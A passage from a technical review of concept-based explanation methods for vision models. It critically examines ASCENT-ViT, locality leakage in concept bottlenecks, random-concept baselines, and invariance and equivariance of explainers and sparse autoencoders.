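L_class is the usual penalty for wrong labels. A is the table of attention weights, H is the table of target weights based on human annotations (of which patches contain a red wing, for example), and the last term adds up the squared differences between them. The number λ sets how much weight this term gets. The explanations can fairly be called "plausible by construction" because training pulls them directly towards what people have marked.

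Rigotti and colleagues also tested whether the attention weights are related to the model's decision. They inserted the patches of a bird photograph one at a time and recorded when the model recognised the species. The chance of recognition reached half its maximum after 34 patches when they were inserted in order of attention, against 60 in random order. The weights therefore carry some information about the decision. But random order is an easy baseline to beat, because many of the patches it inserts show only sky and branches. Any method that finds the bird would do better, even if it could not distinguish the bird's parts.

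Another example is more relevant, though it is only one image. Recolouring a red cardinal blue moved attention from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", among other concepts, and changed the prediction to "indigo bunting".

### Convolutional features for a transformer

Sinha and colleagues object that the generic head ignores scale. Its only input is the patch tokens of a standard vision transformer, which all represent squares of the same size, usually 16 by 16 pixels. ASCENT-ViT gives the head more information in three steps.

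A small convolutional network first processes the original image, separately from the transformer, and produces features at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the image's resolution. For a 224-pixel image, these form grids of 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions, or 1,029 feature vectors in total. (The paper lists the three sizes as 1024, 196 and 16, which do not add up to its own total of 1,029.) A bird's eye might fill one cell of the finest grid, while a cell of the coarsest grid covers much of the head.

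Next, ASCENT-ViT mixes these features into the patch tokens by deformable attention, a technique from object detection. Ordinary attention would compare each patch token with all 1,029 vectors. Deformable attention reads only a few. It starts from the patch's own position in each grid, computes some small offsets from the patch token, reads the features at the displaced points and adds them up with learned weights. With four points in each of three grids and 16 attention heads working in parallel, each patch token receives information from 192 sampled points. The result enters the token as follows:

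z = norm(z_q + ψ · I · MSDA(z_q, p_q, c))

Here z_q is the transformer's patch token, p_q its position, c the set of convolutional features, and MSDA the multi-scale deformable attention just described. The function norm rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. The learned vector I controls how much convolutional information enters each channel. It starts at 0.01, so the head begins training with almost pure transformer tokens. Sinha and colleagues set ψ by hand for each dataset: 1 for birds, 2 for handwritten digits and everyday objects, and 0.5 for animals and kidney scans. On the birds, accuracy fell when ψ became too large. They think this happens because the convolutional features then dominate the patch tokens.

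Finally, the mixed tokens z go into the Concept Transformer's head, which computes attention to concepts and uses it to make the prediction. A loss term again pulls the attention towards human annotations. Because the last step is still additive, the proposition about relevances also applies to ASCENT-ViT, with the same limits.

End-to-end training changes the backbone's weights as well as the head's, so the finished model would be a new network even without the convolutional part.

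### Which backbones gain

If ASCENT-ViT helps because it supplies a convolution-like bias, backbones without that bias should gain most. Sinha and colleagues interpret their results this way. They tested the two heads on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used to test concept bottlenecks, and averaged the results over three training runs for each backbone. In the table below, DeiT-Base has the same basic design as ViT-Base but a more data-efficient training method. The DINO version of ViT-Base was first trained on images without labels. "Swin 1x1" passes Swin's final patch representation through one extra convolution, and ST-CNN and MA-CNN are convolutional networks.

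| Backbone | Convolution-like bias | Accuracy with generic head (%) | Accuracy with ASCENT-ViT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | no | 84.41 | 85.71 | 1.30 |
| ViT-Large | no | 86.31 | 87.26 | 0.95 |
| ViT-Base (DINO) | no | 76.5 | 77.2 | 0.7 |
| DeiT-Base | no | 76.81 | 76.96 | 0.15 |
| Swin | yes | 85.71 | 85.74 | 0.03 |
| Swin 1x1 | yes | 86.44 | 86.72 | 0.28 |
| ST-CNN | yes | 82.01 | 82.56 | 0.55 |
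| MA-CNN | yes | 82.84 | 83.32 | 0.48 |

The results give this reading some support. The four backbones without the bias gained 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.34 for the other four, and plain vision transformers had the two largest gains.

But DeiT-Base lacks the convolution-like bias that the module is supposed to supply, and it gained less than the two convolutional networks, which already have that bias. ViT-Base, its DINO version and DeiT-Base share essentially one architecture, yet their gains run from 0.15 to 1.30 points, a wider range than the difference between the two groups. So the way a backbone was trained seems to matter at least as much as its design. Some of these gains are also too small to interpret, because the standard deviation for DeiT-Base with the generic head was 0.8 points, several times its gain.

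The baseline's accuracy is another reason for caution. Rigotti and colleagues reported 88.0% on CUB for the original Concept Transformer, above every ASCENT-ViT figure in the table. Choices unrelated to the convolutional module can therefore change accuracy by more than the module did, although the experiments differ in their details, so the comparison doesn't show that the generic head is better.

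Sinha and colleagues also measured how well the attention maps match the annotations, using the share of annotated concept pixels that the map identifies correctly. AWA2, the second dataset, has photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Backbone | CUB, generic head (%) | CUB, ASCENT-ViT (%) | AWA2, generic head (%) | AWA2, ASCENT-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 82.25 | 83.93 | 64.02 | 64.11 |
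| ViT-Large | 83.55 | 87.21 | 68.04 | 73.12 |
| Swin | 82.28 | 83.41 | 67.84 | 69.66 |

On the birds, Swin gains least, as predicted. On the animals, contrary to the prediction, Swin gains 1.8 points and ViT-Base 0.1. On both, ViT-Large gains far more than ViT-Base, although the two have the same architectural biases and differ in size. On kidney scans, measured by the share of all pixels classified correctly, ViT-Large again gains most (1.5 points, against 0.4 for ViT-Base and 0.2 for Swin), but the standard deviations reach 2.4 points. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that size matters as well as bias, but with three backbones it is difficult to tell how much each contributes.

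AWA2 accuracy barely changed, staying at 62.3% for ViT-Base and rising by 0.1 and 0.2 points for the others. ViT-Large's maps therefore fit the annotations much better than before, while its accuracy in classifying animals stayed almost the same.

### What agreement with annotations measures

The hit rate measures plausibility and does not show what the network used to reach its answer. Suppose a network recognises a bird species from the pattern on the bird's back, but its concept head has learned to highlight the beak whenever the annotators did. The explanation would be wrong despite a high hit rate for "beak".

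The measure also counts only the annotated pixels that a map finds, without penalising it for highlighting others, so a map that marked the whole image as "beak" would score 100%. The kidney figures avoid this problem because they include the background. On AWA2, Sinha and colleagues used the Segment Anything Model, an image-segmentation network, rather than people to draw the reference regions for ten selected concepts, so a high score there means that the map agrees with another network.

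Training the head on annotated regions makes the measure even less informative about the backbone, because the loss rewards the head for reproducing the same kind of annotation that the test checks. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) presents a concept bottleneck trained this way. On six datasets, it beat the strongest competitor by between 8.6 and 42.2 points in a score for agreement with annotated regions. Removing the region objectives from training while keeping the architecture the same lowered the score sharply, so much of the agreement came from the supervision.

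ASCENT-ViT and the generic head both had access to the annotations, so supervision alone can't explain the difference in their results. The difference shows that a head with convolutional features learns to reproduce the annotations better, which is useful if the aim is to outline cysts for a radiologist. In one kidney scan with a small cyst, ASCENT-ViT's map was 91.2% accurate and the generic head's was 88.4%.

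The improvement may even mislead someone who wants to understand the transformer, because the convolutional network performs computation that the transformer doesn't. If a tiny cyst registers only in the convolutional features, the generic head's map will miss it but will reflect the transformer more accurately.

One could measure how often this happens by setting ψ to zero in a trained ASCENT-ViT, which removes only the convolutional contribution. Concepts that then vanish from the maps would be ones the head had been taking from the convolutional network. The test would take little compute, but it is imperfect because the backbone was trained alongside the convolutional features and may have come to rely on them.

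ASCENT-ViT looks easier to defend as a new model than as an explanation of an old one. When Sinha and colleagues corrected wrong concept values by hand, more misclassified images were then classified correctly with ASCENT-ViT than with either the generic head or a concept bottleneck. They corrected only the global concepts. The generic head did worse than the concept bottleneck, which they found surprising.

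### Separating the bias from the extra capacity

Even the gain in accuracy may not come from scale-awareness. The module adds slightly to the parameter count. With ViT-Base, the generic head accounts for 2% of the model's parameters and ASCENT-ViT for 2.4%, a difference of roughly 340,000. The module also gives the head convolutional features on a finer grid than the transformer's, with cells as small as 8 pixels wide, compared with 16 for the patches of ViT-Base. A beak tip that the transformer has blurred into one patch with the sky may be visible in the convolutional features simply because their grid is finer.

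Resolution would explain the small gain on Swin as well as bias does, because Swin starts with patches 4 pixels wide and so has fine detail in its early layers. Neither explanation accounts for DeiT-Base, which gained little despite having coarse patches and no convolution-like bias.

Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of their module separately. On CUB, ViT-Base without concepts reached 82.91%. The generic head raised this to 84.41%, adding the multi-scale features gave 85.17%, and mixing them in by deformable attention gave 85.73%. Each step adds both capacity and a new kind of feature, so we can't separate their effects from these results. The results also come from single runs. On AWA2, single runs show a rise from 62.1% with the generic head to 63.4% with the full module, but the averages over three runs show no rise.

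A better control would keep the module's size constant and remove one property at a time. The convolutional network could produce three sets of features at one resolution instead of three, with the same number of parameters. If the gain comes from using several scales, most of it should disappear. Alternatively, a small transformer with 8-pixel patches could replace the convolutional network, which would remove the convolution but keep the fine grid and the extra capacity. Reporting results by the size of the concept in the image would also help. If the module works through scale-awareness, it should help most with unusually small or large beaks, and little with those of ordinary size.

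In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested a different bias by varying the receptive field, which is how much of the image each feature can depend on. Within one model template, they replaced a ResNet-50, whose late features cover most or all of the picture, with a BagNet, a related convolutional network in which each feature depends only on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. They then froze the concept scores and trained a separate classifier to predict the species from those scores alone. This classifier reached 72% accuracy with the ResNet-50 and 43% with local features. Because the template stayed fixed while the receptive field changed, they can attribute most of the species information in the concept scores to features that reach beyond a small patch.

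Their audit also makes small differences on CUB look less interesting. They trained classifiers on the annotators' concept labels for each image, without the image itself, and the best one identified species with 37.5% accuracy. The labels are noisy and leave out some of what a photograph shows, so this isn't a strict limit on what the concepts can support. But concept models on CUB routinely score above 70%, and both heads compared earlier exceed 76% on every backbone. Much of that accuracy probably comes from information the named concepts don't express, and an extra percentage point may too.

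### Concept scores that depend on the wrong region

A concept head might predict the right concept from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines the local region of a concept as the smallest part of the image that suffices to predict it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside this region do not change its output. The paper measures this in three ways.

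Locality leakage looks for the worst case. An algorithm alters the pixels outside the region so as to change the concept score as much as possible, with the region itself held fixed:

leakage = (1/k) Σ max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|

The sum runs over the k concepts, g_j is the predicted score for concept j, and the maximum is over all images x′ that agree with x inside the region of concept j. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a leakage of 1 means irrelevant pixels can completely reverse a prediction.

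Locality intervention compares pairs of real images from the dataset that have the same true value for a concept, and finds the largest difference between their predicted scores. This avoids bizarre inputs, but the two images can also differ inside the concept's region. A red wing seen from the side may get a higher score than a folded one, and this ordinary error would count as a failure of locality.

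Locality masking measures how much a concept's score changes when the concept's own region of the image is painted over, and compares this with the change when another concept's region is painted over. If a predictor respects locality, the score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

The first experiments used artificial images with up to eight positions, each holding a square or a triangle. The shapes were independent of one another, so information from other positions could not improve a prediction. Convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 with seven layers. Deep networks still leaked more when Raman and colleagues held the number of parameters constant and, in a further experiment, the receptive field. Weight decay and adversarial training did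 not bring leakage below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

Depth had a different effect in fully connected networks, where wider networks mostly leaked more but deeper ones generally leaked less, although the figures varied a lot between runs. The way a concept predictor fails thus depends on its architecture, which supports the case for explainers that take architecture into account. It also means that a rule found in one family of networks may not hold in another. These experiments did not vary the depth of vision transformers, so its effect there remains open.

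The masking results on real photographs are more worrying than the worst-case results, because worst-case changes are a severe test and few people care how a bird classifier handles adversarial noise. For an ordinary concept bottleneck on CUB, hiding the relevant body part changed concept scores by an average of 0.113, and hiding an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. The model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was painted black. The gap was larger on COCO (0.144 against 0.095), which contains everyday scenes and whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

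Raman and colleagues see some promise in newer concept bottlenecks, which represent each concept by a whole vector or by a probability distribution. These reduced leakage on the artificial images from 1.0 to 0.72 and 0.64. On CUB, however, their scores changed by 0.035 or less under either mask. A user of the explanation would want the score for "tail colour" to change when the tail is masked.

The likely reason is that bird concepts come in bundles. A theorem in the same paper makes this precise. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and wants to predict another. Suppose further that there are s clues among the known concepts, such as "the back is white", each of which occurs in at least a share β of images and each of which predicts the unknown concept with an error of at most α. Then some predictor achieves an error of no more than

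α + (1 − β)^s

without examining the unknown concept's region. If ten clues occur independently, each in 30% of images and each wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. More varied training data should weaken such clues, and the researchers did find lower intervention scores when they trained on more combinations of concepts. On CUB and COCO, half of the available combinations brought the score down to 0.14.

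The usual way of labelling CUB further strengthens the correlations between concepts. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave all images of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% on the standard test. To score much higher, a model must recognise the species and report what is typical for it, including legs hidden behind a branch.

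Even a strictly local architecture doesn't ensure that a concept's score comes from the body part it describes. In the BagNet models, each concept score comes from a single small patch, so the researchers could see exactly which one. When they trained on species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head, because the head identifies the species and the species determines the labels.

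A further complication with attention-based concept heads such as ASCENT-ViT is that patch tokens mix information from the whole image. An attention map could cover exactly the tail even if the information in those tokens came from the animal's head. High agreement between the map and annotations would not reveal this, but hiding the tail and checking whether the "tail colour" score changes would.

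### Random concepts that classify well

Designers of concept heads also like to report accuracy, but a head can achieve good accuracy with meaningless concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep a trained backbone frozen, compute concept scores from its activations with a linear layer, and predict the class from those scores. They replaced the learned concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier.

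As the number of random "concepts" increased, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. This happened on CUB, two sets of small photographs and a set of artificial images. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the activations of a network have just two dimensions, a₁ and a₂, and the score for "goldfinch" is a₁. Two random concepts might come out as

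c₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

c₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

A final classifier that computes 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ recovers a₁ exactly, and so gives the original goldfinch score. Someone could name c₁ "yellow belly" and c₂ "short beak". The explanation for each goldfinch would then refer to its belly and beak, and the model would be as accurate as before.

The same trick works whenever the activations lie in an m-dimensional flat subspace and there are at least m random concepts, because the final classifier can then reconstruct the activations and apply the original last layer to them. Real activations need not lie in a flat subspace, but they seem to concentrate near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the layer. By a result from geometry, random projections approximately preserve distances on smooth surfaces of this sort, and the number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but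 only with the logarithm of the layer's. A few hundred concepts may therefore be enough to pass on most of the information in a large layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested only convolutional backbones, but the algebra doesn't depend on convolution and should apply to transformers too.

They then examined bottlenecks with learned concepts, using artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. One bottleneck learned its concepts from images that looked very different from those in the task. On the task, its concept scores were right 77% of the time, yet its final classifier reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced this classifier with the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained classifier had evidently learned to decode concept scores that didn't mean what their names suggested. The same swap reduced the accuracy of another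 bottleneck, whose concept labels came from an automatic object detector, from 100% to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

In this work, a concept projection is "faithful" if its scores match the true concept labels on the task's images. This only requires that the concepts be named correctly, so a projection could be faithful even if the original network never used them. But a bottleneck that fails this condition is useless as any kind of explanation, and accuracy does not reveal the failure.

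The Concept Transformer experiments include a similar comparison. With λ set to zero, training ignores the annotations and the concept vectors can stand for anything. On a set of everyday objects with 64 attributes, a head trained this way classified 61.2% of images correctly. Raising λ to 2 cut the error on the concepts from 0.246 to 0.074 but barely changed accuracy, which was 61.5%. On CUB, the annotations raised accuracy from 76.9% to 88.0% according to the table of results, though the text of the paper puts the gain at 8.2 points. The annotations for CUB include the locations of body parts, which probably help a model learn from only a few dozen photographs per species.

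ASCENT-ViT needs the same comparison. One could train it and the generic head on annotations with randomly shuffled concept names and locations, and see whether the convolutional features still add 1.3 points on ViT-Base. If they did, the gain would come from better features for telling birds apart and would not be evidence for scale-aware concepts.

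## Keeping the network's symmetries

ASCENT-ViT gives a transformer an ability it lacks. An explainer can also make the opposite mistake, drawing distinctions that the network doesn't. For example, a network might give a photograph the same zebra score wherever the zebra stands, while the explainer reports "striped" only for zebras on the left. Crabbé and van der Schaar designed their measures to catch such errors.

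### Scores for explanations

A symmetry group G is a set of transformations in which performing one after another gives another member of the set, every member has an inverse, and one member leaves everything unchanged. The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The shifts of an image also form a group if its opposite edges are joined, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. Shifts of an ordinary photograph don't form a group, because no shift can bring back the strip that has left the frame.

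Write g·x for the image x after the transformation g. A network f is invariant under G if, for every g and x,

f(g·x) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(g·x) = g′·f(x)

where g′ is the corresponding transformation of the output. The two need not be identical. A shift of the image by eight pixels may correspond to a shift of a coarse feature map by one cell.

An explanation is also a function of the image, so the same definitions apply to it. For an invariant classifier, a list of concepts should be invariant too, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter to the output, should move along with the object and so be equivariant. For an explainer e, Crabbé and van der Schaar define two scores:

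Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(g·x), e(x))

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(g·x), g′·e(x))

The sums run over all transformations g in the group, and s measures how similar two explanations are. For numerical explanations, s is the cosine similarity, and for lists of concepts marked present or absent, it is the share of entries that match. A score of 1 means the explainer is perfectly invariant or equivariant for that image. Some groups are too large to sum over. A cloud of 1,000 points, for example, has more orderings than any computer could try, so the researchers estimate the score from 50 random orderings.

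### Which layer to read

Most concept explainers have the form e(x) = c(h(x)), where h gives the activations of some layer and c is a classifier that decides which concepts are present. If the layer is invariant, the explanation must be invariant too:

e(g·x) = c(h(g·x)) = c(h(x)) = e(x)

The proof holds for any classifier c, good or bad. It fails if the layer is equivariant but not invariant, and the layers before the final pooling in a convolutional classifier are at best equivariant.

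For example, suppose a feature map has one channel and four positions joined in a ring, and the network outputs the average of the four values. A picture with the pattern at position one gives the map (1, 0, 0, 0), and a picture with the pattern at position three gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The output is 0.25 for both. Suppose also that the example pictures for the concept all show the pattern at position one, so the concept vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the first map is 1 and with the second is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the explainer detects the pattern in the first picture and misses it in the second, although the network gives both the same output.

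The first picture gets an invariance score of 1/4 because the explainer finds the pattern only in the unshifted copy. The second gets 3/4 because the explainer's results agree on three of the four copies, even though it misses the pattern in all three. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the scores as only one criterion among several, since an explainer that ignores the network can also score 1.

Averaging the explanation over the whole group fixes this. In the example, the products with the four shifted maps are 1, 0, 0 and 0 in some order, so the average is 0.25 wherever the pattern started. This works in general because shifting the picture beforehand only changes the order of the terms in the sum. With a linear explainer, averaging the concept vector itself gives the same result. Here the averaged vector is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which computes exactly the network's output, so averaging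 both makes the explanation consistent and recovers the quantity the network uses.

If the explainer only outputs present or absent, the average is instead the share of transformed copies in which it detects the concept. A value of 0.25 then doesn't mean that the pattern is faint. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn about this and prefer methods that are invariant by design, but none was available for concepts. Neither concept vectors nor concept activation regions, a variant with curved boundaries, guarantees invariance.

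### Experiments with invariant networks

The experiments covered several kinds of data, each with a network that is invariant, or nearly so, under a suitable group. These are the ones with concepts:

| Data | Network | Transformations | Examples of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG) | convolutional | shifts in time | premature ventricular beat |
| Molecules | graph network | reordering of atoms | nitroso group |
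| 3D objects as clouds of points | Deep Set | reordering of points | has a foot, elongated |
| Small pictures of clothes | convolutional | shifts | top, shoe |
| Two sets of colour photographs | rotation-aware residual network | rotations and reflections | vehicle |

The researchers made the convolutional networks for the heartbeats and the clothes exactly invariant by joining the edges of the input, as in the example above, and pooling over all positions at the end. They also added a border of ten black pixels to the pictures of clothes so that a shift would not cut anything off.

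The concept explainers behaved as the proof predicts. On the exactly invariant networks, they were invariant when they used a layer after the pooling, but not when they used an equivariant layer. Averaging over more transformations steadily raised the invariance score, which reached 1 with the full group. The score rose faster for concept activation regions than for concept vectors, so the regions needed fewer runs of the network.

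The choice of layer matters more for some methods than for others. Crabbé and van der Schaar report invariance scores for two related methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training images with similar activations. With one of the rotation-aware networks, the simpler method scored 0.98 at a late layer and 0.64 at an early one, while the other, SimplEx, scored 0.87 and 0.83.

For the image sets, the concept labels came from the class labels, so every picture of a sandal or boot counted as a picture of a "shoe". Concepts that cut across classes, such as "striped", might behave differently.

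### Networks that are only nearly invariant

The proof requires exact invariance, which few networks for photographs have. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined what happens when invariance is only approximate. Their rotation-aware networks start with a strong bias towards invariance, but training can weaken it. The predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients of the output with respect to the pixels lost their equivariance, and so did the saliency methods that use those gradients.

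The four-position map shows how this is possible. Adding 0.01 · sin(100h₁) to the average, where h₁ is the value at position one, changes the output by at most 0.01. But the derivative of the new term with respect to h₁ is cos(100h₁), which varies between −1 and 1, while the derivative of the average is only 0.25 at each position. So a network can be invariant for practical purposes and still have gradients that depend heavily on position.

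TCAV scores are also built from gradients, so they may be fragile in the same way. This is a conjecture, because Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the concept classifiers rather than TCAV scores, and they report the clearest losses for saliency methods. They conclude that an explainer's good score on an exactly invariant network is weak evidence of how it will behave on a nearly invariant one.

Reading concepts from a later layer helps only partly. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) compares a network's activations for an image with those for a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy. Its equivariance score measures how well a linear map can match the two sets of activations, and its invariance score measures how well the spatial features also stay in place. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth. Invariance rose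 from about 0.11 to 0.34 in the deepest layer, still far below the 1 that the guarantee requires. The scores apply only to layers that still have a grid of positions, so the features after the final pooling may be more invariant.

### Concept vectors with a position

If a network isn't invariant, making its explanations invariant is a mistake. Suppose the output in the example were instead the value at position one. A pattern there would give an output of 1, and the same pattern at position three would give 0. The concept vector (1, 0, 0, 0) would then describe the network perfectly. Averaging it over the shifts would give 0.25 for both pictures and hide the fact that the network responds to the pattern only at position one. For this reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar advise averaging only when the network is invariant.

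In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used concept vectors that depend on position. They generated a dataset called Elements, in which each picture contains four shapes of various colours and textures. In one version, some classes depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left", so a network can learn those classes only if it can distinguish left from right. They then collected three sets of example pictures for stripes (anywhere, only on the left, only on the right) and fitted concept vectors to each set.

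Write v(i, j, d) for a concept vector's entry for channel d at position (i, j) of a convolutional layer. The vector's length at one position is

n(i, j) = √(Σ v(i, j, d)²)

with the sum running over the channels. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms and draw them as a map. For stripes on the left, the norms were large on the left and close to zero on the right, and for stripes on the right it was the other way round. For stripes anywhere, the average map was flat.

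They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles on the left". The concepts "stripes" and "stripes on the left" had high scores, but the scores for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the network was not translation invariant with respect to stripes. Averaging the concept vectors over all shifts would have hidden this.

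The conclusion must be right in this case, since no translation-invariant network could learn the class. But the comparison can give a wrong result when used as a general test. Suppose the output in the four-position example is the largest of the four values instead of their average. This network is exactly invariant under shifts. But for a pattern at position one, the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0), because small changes to the other values don't affect the maximum. If every image of the class has the pattern at position one, the concept vector for position one gets a TCAV score of 1 and the vector for position three gets 0. The test would then show a dependence on position that comes from the images, not from the network. Adding shifted copies of the class images would solve the problem, since both vectors would then score 0.25.

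A patchy map of spatial norms from a single vector may be nothing but noise. Nicolson and colleagues found that single vectors for "striped" had uneven maps even when the example pictures had no preferred location. The unevenness differed from run to run, and only the average over many vectors was flat. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) explain a good part of this in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They show that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures used to fit it. Averaging over several runs with fresh random pictures reduces the variance in the same way.

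More random pictures won't remove every bias, though, because the theorem keeps the concept pictures fixed while N grows. If the stripes in those pictures are mostly on the left, the vector will converge to a direction that favours the left. Finding such a bias requires changing the concept pictures, for instance by mirroring them.

Some concepts do belong in a particular part of the image. In photographs of skin lesions, the round opening of the instrument can leave the corners black, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking that the map for "dark corners" is concentrated in the corners. A ruler may lie anywhere in such a photograph, so its map should be roughly uniform. Whether a concept vector should vary with position therefore depends on the concept as well as the network.

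Nicolson and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Elements. Vectors for the left and the right again gave different TCAV scores, though the differences were substantially smaller than for a ResNet-50. They call the result preliminary. The diagnostic seems to carry over to the transformer, but it is harder to check there because they could not draw maps of spatial norms.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

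Averaging removes all trace of the transformation from an explanation. It would be better to separate what an image contains from how someone has turned it, and to keep both. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, attempt this for rotations and reflections. Ordinary SAEs rest on the assumption that the activations have the form

ψ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the dictionary direction for concept i and zᵢ(x) is the amount of that concept in the image. If the activations change when the image turns, an ordinary SAE may need four dictionary entries for one L-shaped object, one for each orientation. Erdogan and Lucic extend the assumption to

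ψ(g·x) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g) Dᵢ

where ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the transformation but not on the image. The amounts stay the same, and all the directions change together. The L-shape then needs one entry, and the matrix supplies the other three orientations.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) describes an earlier method that stored the orientations separately, using a dictionary in which every feature has one block for each transformation in the group. Applied to a layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, the method showed that curve detectors match themselves only after a full turn, while a line detector does so after half a turn. The method is useful for finding each feature's symmetry, but the dictionary grows with the size of the group.

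Erdogan and Lucic instead learn a single matrix M for a quarter turn. Two quarter turns are then M², and three are M³. (Reflections need a second matrix.) They train the SAE and the matrix independently of each other. For the SAE, which has an encoder E and a decoder D, they compare three losses, all of which push it to give the same coefficients for every orientation of an image:

- The canonical loss, ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(g·x)))‖², makes the SAE reconstruct the upright version from any rotated one.
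- The latent loss adds λ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(g·x))‖² to the usual reconstruction error for the upright image, which penalises coefficients that change with rotation.
- The output loss adds λ‖D(E(ψ(x))) − D(E(ψ(g·x)))‖² instead, which penalises reconstructions that change.

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The matrix has a loss of its own,

‖ψ(gᵖ·x) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

where gᵖ stands for p quarter turns. M starts as the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the activations don't change at all, and training moves it away from there as far as the activations require. To reconstruct the activations of a rotated image, one applies the SAE and then multiplies the result by Mᵖ.

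Learning the matrix is safer than assuming that features only move with the picture. In an example from Schlesinger and colleagues, a filter detects changes in brightness from left to right. Rotating the image by 180 degrees moves the filter's response to the opposite position and reverses its sign. A learned matrix can account for this sign change.

### How well a matrix describes a rotation

Erdogan and Lucic tested the extended assumption on five networks. The first three processed artificial images with a simple shape in each quadrant, and the other two processed images of galaxies and of blood cells. For quarter turns, the table gives R², the share of the variance in the rotated image's activations that a prediction explains. "No change" predicts that the activations are the same as for the upright image.

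| Network | Images | R², no change | R², learned M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Fully connected autoencoder | shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer | shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| DinoBloom (vision transformer) | blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

In the convolutional autoencoder, the activations change almost completely when the image rotates, and M accounts for nearly all of the change. The vision transformer's activations hardly change. M removes about three fifths of that small error, but only about half of the error for the blood cells and somewhat over a third for the galaxies. So on real images the assumption is a decent approximation, but much of the error remains.

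A high R² is also weaker evidence of a symmetry than it looks. Suppose a network computes ψ(x) = Wx, where W is an invertible matrix. Rotating an image is a linear operation g on its pixels, so ψ(g·x) = (WgW⁻¹)ψ(x), and M = WgW⁻¹ fits perfectly even if W is random. This network preserves the image, but it need not represent an upright L and a sideways L as the same thing. Autoencoders are trained to preserve the image, so the near-perfect R² values for the two autoencoders are less surprising than they seem.

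There are also exactly equivariant representations whose transformation no matrix can describe. Suppose a transformation turns the values v₁ and v₂ into 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ and 0.8v₁ − 0.6v₂, and a layer stores v₁, v₂ and v₁². After the transformation, the third value is 0.36v₁² + 0.96v₁v₂ + 0.64v₂². The stored values are enough to compute this, but no matrix can produce the product v₁v₂ from them. Schlesinger and colleagues tested a representation of this kind, and the linear maps they fitted left errors near 0.7, where 0 would be a perfect fit. They note that squared quantities, such as attention scores, are common in real networks. The problem may therefore matter for transformers in particular.

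### Better features despite worse reconstruction

To test whether the method recovers the right concepts, Erdogan and Lucic first used a toy model whose concepts they had chosen. The model has 16 dimensions and between 8 and 32 concept directions. Each concept is present in a random selection of inputs, and a known matrix rotates all the directions. With more than 16 concepts, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so they begin to interfere. In these cases, the equivariant SAEs matched the true directions better than ordinary SAEs and detected more reliably which concepts were present, but their reconstructions were worse. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs had learned directions that match no true concept but help to reconstruct many different inputs.

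The toy model satisfies the extended assumption by construction, so it shows that the method works if the assumption is true, but not that the assumption is true of any real network.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so the researchers trained probes to predict known properties of the image from the SAE's output. For the artificial shapes, the simplest question was whether the image contained a given shape, and the most specific was whether it contained that shape in a given quadrant and orientation. With 16 selected SAE features, eight of them active at a time, the average F1 score for the simplest question under quarter turns was 0.87 for the equivariant SAEs and at most 0.83 for the ordinary ones. For the most specific question, with reflections included, the best equivariant SAE scored 0.62 and the best ordinary one 0.45. An ordinary SAE scored higher in at least one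 comparison, where the question was about shape and quadrant and the group included reflections. There, a wide ordinary SAE reached 0.64 and the best equivariant one 0.60.

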